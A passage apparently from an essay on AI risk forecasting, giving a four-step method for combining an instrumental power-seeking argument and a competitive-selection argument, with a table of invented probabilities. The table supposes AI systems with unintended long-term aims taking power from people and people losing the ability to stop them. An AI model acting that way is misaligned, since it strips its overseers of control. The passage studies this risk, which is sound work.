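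Respondents who have read the same arguments may share the same mistakes, so their answers are not independent judgements. Carlsmith notices a similar problem in his own case. He discusses AI risk mostly with people who were already worried about it, and he expects this to distort his views in ways that are hard to correct.

### A procedure for combining the arguments

A forecaster who wants to use both arguments can build her own estimate in four steps.

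1. List the premises that each argument needs in order to predict catastrophe.
2. Mark the premises that both arguments need.
3. Estimate the shared premises once, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.
4. Assume that all the shared premises are true, estimate what remains of each argument, and combine the two remainders.

The following figures are invented. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises its argument needs are true.

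| Premise | Which argument needs it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems do much of the world's work. | Both | 60% |
| People lose the practical ability to stop or withdraw them. | Both | 50% |
| Some systems have long-term aims that their developers did not intend. | Instrumental | 40% |
| Those systems find it worthwhile to take power from people, and do so. | Instrumental | 50% |
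| Companies compete to deploy AI systems. | Selection | 70% |
| Competition spreads traits that push people out of power. | Selection | 40% |

The shared premises have a 30% chance of being true. If they are, the instrumental argument has a further 20% chance of being right about catastrophe and the selection argument a further 28%. If these remainders are independent, the chance that at least one is right is

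20% + 28% − (20% × 28%) = 42.4%.

Multiplying by 30% gives a total risk of 12.7%. Adding the probabilities of the two complete routes, 6% and 8.4%, would have given 14.4%.

The forecaster should then check whether the remainders are independent. She can ask whether she would still give the selection argument 28% if the shared premises were true but no system had long-term aims that its developers did not intend. If she would lower that figure, the remainders overlap more than they would if independent. At one extreme, the instrumental route succeeds only when the selection route also does, and the total is 8.4%. At the other, the two never succeed together, and the total is 14.4%. If she can't say how they are related, she should report that range.

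If either argument has changed her mind about a shared premise, she should revise that premise before combining anything, since it affects both routes.
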